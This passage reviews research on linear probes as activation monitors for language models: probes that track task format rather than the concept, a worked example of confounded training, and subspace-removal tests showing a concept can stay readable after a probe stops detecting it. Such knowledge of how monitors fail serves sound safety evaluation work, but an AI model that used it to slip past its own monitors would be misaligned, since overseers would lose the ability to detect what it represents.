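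All three studies cover only yes-or-no questions, so none of them tests a monitor that reads a position on a manifold. Such a monitor would not necessarily do better, since extra directions barely improved the reading of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Probes that detect the wrong thing

An accurate monitor may respond to something that merely accompanied the concept in its training data. McKenzie and colleagues tested a probe that classified a harmless question about using an "emergency exit" as high-stakes, and the classification changed when they removed the word "emergency". Truth probes that failed on negated statements are another example. For this reason, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study that reviews those failures, prioritizes results on unfamiliar data.

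In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined the claim that models represent different kinds of reasoning separately. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one each for deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from patterns) and abduction (finding the best explanation). At layer 32, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each benchmark had its own vocabulary and style, and the abductive problems offered two possible answers while the others offered four.

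The researchers then used linear regression to remove the part of the activations that was predictable from the benchmark, the number of options and the response length. The probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing. They conclude that the separation was entirely due to format.

That conclusion is too strong because each benchmark stands for exactly one kind of reasoning, so removing the differences between benchmarks also removes the differences between kinds of reasoning. The accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the probe had detected reasoning perfectly. The study does show that the original 100% accuracy is not evidence for separate representations of different kinds of reasoning.

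The other experiments by Sahoo and colleagues are suggestive at most. When they steered the model from one kind of reasoning towards another, 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the intended one. A more decisive test would present each kind of reasoning in every format, train the probe on some formats and test it on the others.

Extra dimensions would usually make this kind of error worse. Suppose a concept shifts activations by 1 along one axis, the format shifts them by 3 along another, and both axes have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, the concept and the format always occur together:

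| Probe | Accuracy in training | Accuracy when every text has the same format |
|---|---|---|
| Concept axis only | 69% | 69% |
| Both axes, with the weights that are best in training | 94% | 56% |

With the second dimension, the probe performs much better in training but only slightly better than guessing in use, even with the best possible cut-off. An ordinary linear probe already has this problem because its single direction is fitted in a space with thousands of dimensions. A quadratic probe can also rely on combinations of formatting features.

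Adding dimensions to a probe helps if the training data separate the concept from the format. The probe can then measure the format and subtract its effect, which a fixed single direction can't do if the format also shifts activations along that direction. Training on both affirmative and negated statements helped truth probes in this way. Before adding directions, it makes sense to collect texts in which the concept and the suspected confounder occur separately, and to check whether the alarm goes off for the concept but not for the confounder alone.

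A common control for probes, used by Wang and colleagues, is to train a second probe on labels assigned at random to each word and subtract its score from that of the real probe. This discounts what a probe can achieve by memorising words. But it can't show whether a real label always coincides with a certain format, because the random labels have no connection to format.

### Information outside the probe's subspace

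A monitor can work well with a subspace that contains only part of what the model represents about a concept. One way to find out is to remove the subspace from the activations and test what a probe can still read:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are perpendicular directions that span the subspace. A frozen probe trained before the subspace is removed shows whether the old monitor still works afterward, and a new probe trained on the altered activations shows whether the information is still there.

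*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to how models represent the language of a text, using mathematics problems in eleven languages and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of its methods finds the subspace from the mean activations for the eleven languages, which differ in at most ten dimensions. At selected middle layers, removing ten dimensions reduced the frozen probe's accuracy to between 24% and 36% in three models, but in the fourth it was still 94.6%. Newly trained probes still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time in all four models, whatever the layer and the number of dimensions removed.

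This is consistent with the limit of K − 1 dimensions for K values, because Punglia and colleagues found the subspace with one collection of problems and tested it on another. Removing all the differences between the eleven means should leave a linear probe almost nothing to work with in the first collection, as removing the benchmark differences did in the reasoning study. In the second collection, the languages evidently also differed along other directions. Ten dimensions can be enough to tell eleven languages apart in one set of texts without containing everything that distinguishes them in new ones.

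The subspaces also left out much of what changes in translation. At the middle layers where the subspaces captured least, ten dimensions from the language means accounted for 24 to 45% of the squared difference between two versions of the same problem in the second collection. A second method, based on differences between translations of each problem, accounted for 30 to 46%. On held-out problems from the first collection, increasing this method's dimensions from 10 to 100 raised the share from 48% to 74% in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the remainder may be unrelated to language itself, because translation also changes the wording and the number of tokens.

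A frozen probe's failure does not show that the removed directions are specific to the concept, either. In the same three models, removing the ten directions of greatest variance, which the researchers found without language labels, also greatly reduced the probe's accuracy. Removing ten random directions had no effect.

A probe used as a monitor can stop working while the model still represents the concept. Steering or further training could shift activations along the directions the probe uses and leave the same information available elsewhere. A developer who changes a model should therefore retest the monitor on labelled texts, and train a new probe on the changed activations before concluding that the concept has disappeared.
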